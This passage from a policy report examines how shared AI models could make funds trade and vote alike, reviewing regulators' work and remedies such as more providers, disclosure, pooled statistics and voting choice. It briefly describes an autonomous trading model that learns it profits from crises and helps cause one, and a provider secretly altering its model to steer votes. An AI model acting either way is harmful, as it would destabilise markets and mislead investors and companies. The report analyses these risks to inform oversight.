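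A rule that applied only to funds that knew their models overlapped would be easier to obey. But it would give managers a reason not to find out which models other funds use, and the funds that avoided finding out would still vote the same way.

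## What financial regulators fear and which remedies have been tested

Financial regulators worry about funds acting alike, even without an agreement to do so. But their main concern is trading, and several remedies they have discussed would not affect how funds vote.

### Similar trades in a crisis

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it named four weaknesses that AI could make worse: reliance on a few outside suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks, and problems with models and data. It warned that common models and data sources could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, according to Investment Executive, a trade newspaper.

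The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how AI could destabilise markets. Funds could take similar positions because they use the same few models or data sets, or because they design their own models in much the same way. If they have borrowed to invest and prices fall, many may have to sell at once. Lenders could misprice the same risk because their models share a flaw. A trading model that acts on its own might also learn that it earns more in a crisis and help cause one.

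The Bank presents these as possibilities and stresses how uncertain they are. It also says AI might make markets safer, because better risk management could leave fewer funds exposed to a sudden fall, and managers could offer clients more customised portfolios, which would make holdings less alike. The Bank cites an International Monetary Fund survey in which respondents named herding and market concentration most often when asked about the risks of generative AI in capital markets. The survey shows what people in the industry fear but doesn't measure how similarly funds behave.

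Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, updated this assessment in 2026. In April, she told a parliamentary committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks could grow quickly. In June, she said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that AI agents could amplify price swings in a crisis if they reacted similarly to the same trigger. Her most immediate concern was cyberattacks.

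None of these three Bank of England publications covers shareholder voting, understandably, since the Bank's task is to keep the financial system stable. Securities regulators such as the SEC oversee voting, but their recent measures have focused on proxy advisers and managers' duties.

### Missing data and unfinished experiments

The FSB surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected data on AI use, but few collected any on AI-related market correlations. A few asked firms to rank herding against other risks, which again measures opinion. Most reporting is voluntary, and authorities define AI differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The FSB concluded that monitoring was still at an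 early stage.

The Bank of England monitors AI risks in markets through its AI survey, conversations with firms, data on prices and positions, and outside research. It may later add reports of AI-related incidents, as well as exercises that cover the whole financial system. None of its current sources matches models' answers with the trades that followed, so the Bank can't use them to estimate ρ directly.

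The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will use a simulation to compare portfolios chosen by language-model agents with those chosen by fixed-rule programs, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less correlated. BIS also plans to study these effects under stress and test ways to change the agents' behaviour. The project is under way and has no published findings yet. It covers how agents allocate money, but researchers could use a similar method to test how agents vote.

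A regulator would need to test more than one kind of AI, because Q-learning programs and language models behaved very differently in the mutual-fund experiment described earlier. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) suggest circuit breakers, which pause trading after sharp price moves, and suggest that financial firms find out whether their customers use AI tools. They give these as their own views in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin article.

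### What supervision of suppliers covers

Regulators already have powers over some of the technology companies that financial firms depend on. Since 13 July 2026, British regulators have overseen Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties", according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. These suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents. The oversight covers only the resilience of those services.

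The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). EU supervisors say it aims to promote "the sound management of ICT risk" by critical information technology providers, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

These regimes could help if a model went offline just before a shareholder vote. They would do little if the model stayed online and gave forty funds the same bad advice, because the service would not have failed. A vendor could also rewrite its default voting instructions without causing a reportable incident. The regimes may help indirectly, since a fund that keeps a second model ready for outages can also use that model to check the first one's advice.

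The parliamentary committee had asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, but the first four companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Breeden confirmed by letter that the Treasury could add an AI supplier if a failure of its services threatened financial stability, but this power would not cover a model that worked normally and gave every fund the same answer. The Bank acknowledged in 2025 that greater reliance on common models might "require different forms of oversight or response".

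### Remedies for shared models and trades

The table compares the main remedies. Most of the evidence comes from simulated trading, and hardly any concerns votes.

| Remedy | What it would change | Use against a voting bloc | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More providers | Fewer funds would share one model | Good against steering by one provider, weaker against shared error | Simulated trading |
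| Different risk rules and trading times | Funds would sell less at once | None | Simulated trading |
| Market-wide halts | Trading would stop for a time | None | Mixed results from simulated pauses |
| Disclosure of models | Outsiders could look for blocs | Indirect | None |
| Notice and testing of updates | Steering through an update would be harder | Good against large, general shifts | None for votes |
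| Pooled statistics | Regulators could measure correlation | Indirect | None |
| Passing votes to clients | Managers would control fewer votes | Depends on what clients choose | Estimates from real votes |

**More providers** would probably limit a provider's power to steer votes much more than they would limit shared error. Suppose the forty funds always follow their models, and the votes of funds with different providers have a correlation of 0.5. If all forty use one provider, their support for a proposal typically varies by 10 percentage points of the company's votes around its average. With ten providers serving four funds each, it varies by 7.4 points, and with a separate provider for each fund, by 7.2. But a provider that secretly changed its model would affect 20% of the company's votes if it served every fund, and only 2% if it were one of ten. If rival models were as alike as copies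 of one model, which Ross and colleagues' small sample can't rule out, more providers would limit only steering.

Kohli's simulation suggests that market-wide falls could be much smaller if funds used different risk rules and trading times. These differences would not weaken a voting bloc, because a vote counts the same whether a fund submits it a week or a day before the deadline.

Breeden asked, without calling for one, whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. A halt would give people time to check a false news story, but it would be unlikely to stop forty funds from slowly selling one company's shares over fifty days. Breeden also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. This might discourage agents from selling in a crisis, but every fund would then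 share another instruction, and a mistake in it would affect them all.

**Disclosure of models.** American funds already publish their votes. If they also named the model and version behind each vote, researchers could check whether funds that share a model vote more alike. Funds would need to report whether they had followed the model's advice, and vendors would have to tell them which foundation model their products use. However, companies could use the disclosures to tailor their documents to a particular model, and attackers could use them to choose which model to target. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing the names several months after each shareholder meeting. For trades, funds could report their models to the regulator in confidence to avoid revealing their strategies to competitors.

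Developers could notify funds of each update and keep the old version available so that funds can compare the two on past ballots. A single fund might test too few ballots to notice a modest shift, but if forty funds each tested 25 different ballots and pooled their results, the combined 1,000 would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in support for management. These tests would still miss an error that both versions share, and probably a shift aimed at one company.

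**Pooled statistics.** A regulator could estimate the correlation between funds' votes, ρ, from vote totals without publishing any fund's choice of model, because the number in favour varies more from one contested proposal to the next when votes are more correlated. It would have to compare funds that share a model with funds that don't, on the same proposals, since all funds may agree when one side has the better case. Participation would probably have to be compulsory, or the funds that supervise their models least might stay out.

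Pooled statistics are a sensible first step because they would show whether more expensive remedies are needed, though neither statistics nor disclosure would break up a bloc by itself.

### Passing votes to clients

Splitting a manager's votes among its clients tends to help whichever side the manager opposed. Brav and colleagues found this when they estimated the effect of extending Vanguard's voting-choice programme to all its index funds. Two dissident shareholder proposals that passed in 2024 with Vanguard's support would have failed, because many clients had chosen policies that favoured management. In 2025, the extension would have helped activists whose proposals Vanguard opposed. At eBay, for example, support for a proposal on special meetings would have risen from 49% to about 50.5% if a tenth of Vanguard's votes had gone the other way.

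The same could happen to a bloc of funds that share a model, but only if enough clients took part. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* reports that only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. If clients with 2% of the forty funds' assets took back their votes, the funds would still control 19.6% of the company's votes. Vanguard's programme has grown a lot since the pilot, so participation elsewhere might also rise.

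Brav and colleagues warn that a badly designed programme could give power to the proxy advisers who write the policies on its menu, and whose incentives may be poor. If one adviser used a single AI model to apply every policy, the same mistake could still affect clients with different policies.

Brav and colleagues also doubt that private investors in mutual funds would make votes better informed. They see voting choice mainly as a way to reflect what investors want, and they would let managers keep enough votes to have a reason to study proposals. On this view, voting choice can make votes more varied when clients have different values, but it does little to correct factual errors.

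### AI representatives that run on one model

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* offers a possible answer to low participation. Each investor would describe their background and preferences, perhaps in a long interview, and update them from time to time. An AI representative would then estimate how likely that investor would be to support each proposal. The fund would weight these estimates by how much each investor had put in:

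estimated support = Σ vᵢ × π(xᵢ, p)

Here vᵢ is investor i's share of the fund, xᵢ describes the investor's preferences, p is the proposal, and π is the estimated probability that the investor would support it. The fund could split its votes in proportion to the estimated support or cast them all with the majority.

In one version of the plan, all the investors' representatives use the same model, and only the preferences given to it differ. The representatives could then vote differently because one investor cares about the climate and another only about profit. But if the model misread a proposal and raised every investor's estimated probability of supporting it by 10 points, overall estimated support would also rise by 10 points, because the investors' different preferences would not cancel an error they all shared.

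The harm from the error would depend on how the funds turned the estimates into votes. Suppose the forty funds have similar investors, whose correct probabilities of support are spread evenly between 25% and 65%. The table shows what share of the company's votes the funds would cast for the proposal.

| How the forty funds cast their votes | Without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the estimated probabilities | 9% | 11% |
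| In proportion, after rounding each investor to "for" or "against" | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| All with the majority of each fund's investors | 0% | 20% |

Proportional voting without rounding would keep most of the benefit of having different investors, whereas casting every vote with the majority could recreate the whole bloc. Using several models would help further if their errors differed. The proposal also includes training models on individual investors' preferences, which can make predictions more accurate but may make a model worse at unfamiliar topics. This training may not remove mistakes that come from the underlying model.

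The unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions in May 2025 is a reason to doubt the proposal's claim that AI representatives are "incorruptible". A similar edit could affect every investor's representative at once. The proposal also warns that representatives may be less accurate for some groups, and that investors who delegate every vote may lose interest in how their companies are run.

The plan's designers suggest testing it by comparing the representatives' predictions with investors' actual votes on existing proposals. Researchers could use the same data to measure variety, by checking whether the model errs in the same direction for many investors on the same proposal. If it does, adding investors would not make the vote total more reliable, even if each representative were usually right.
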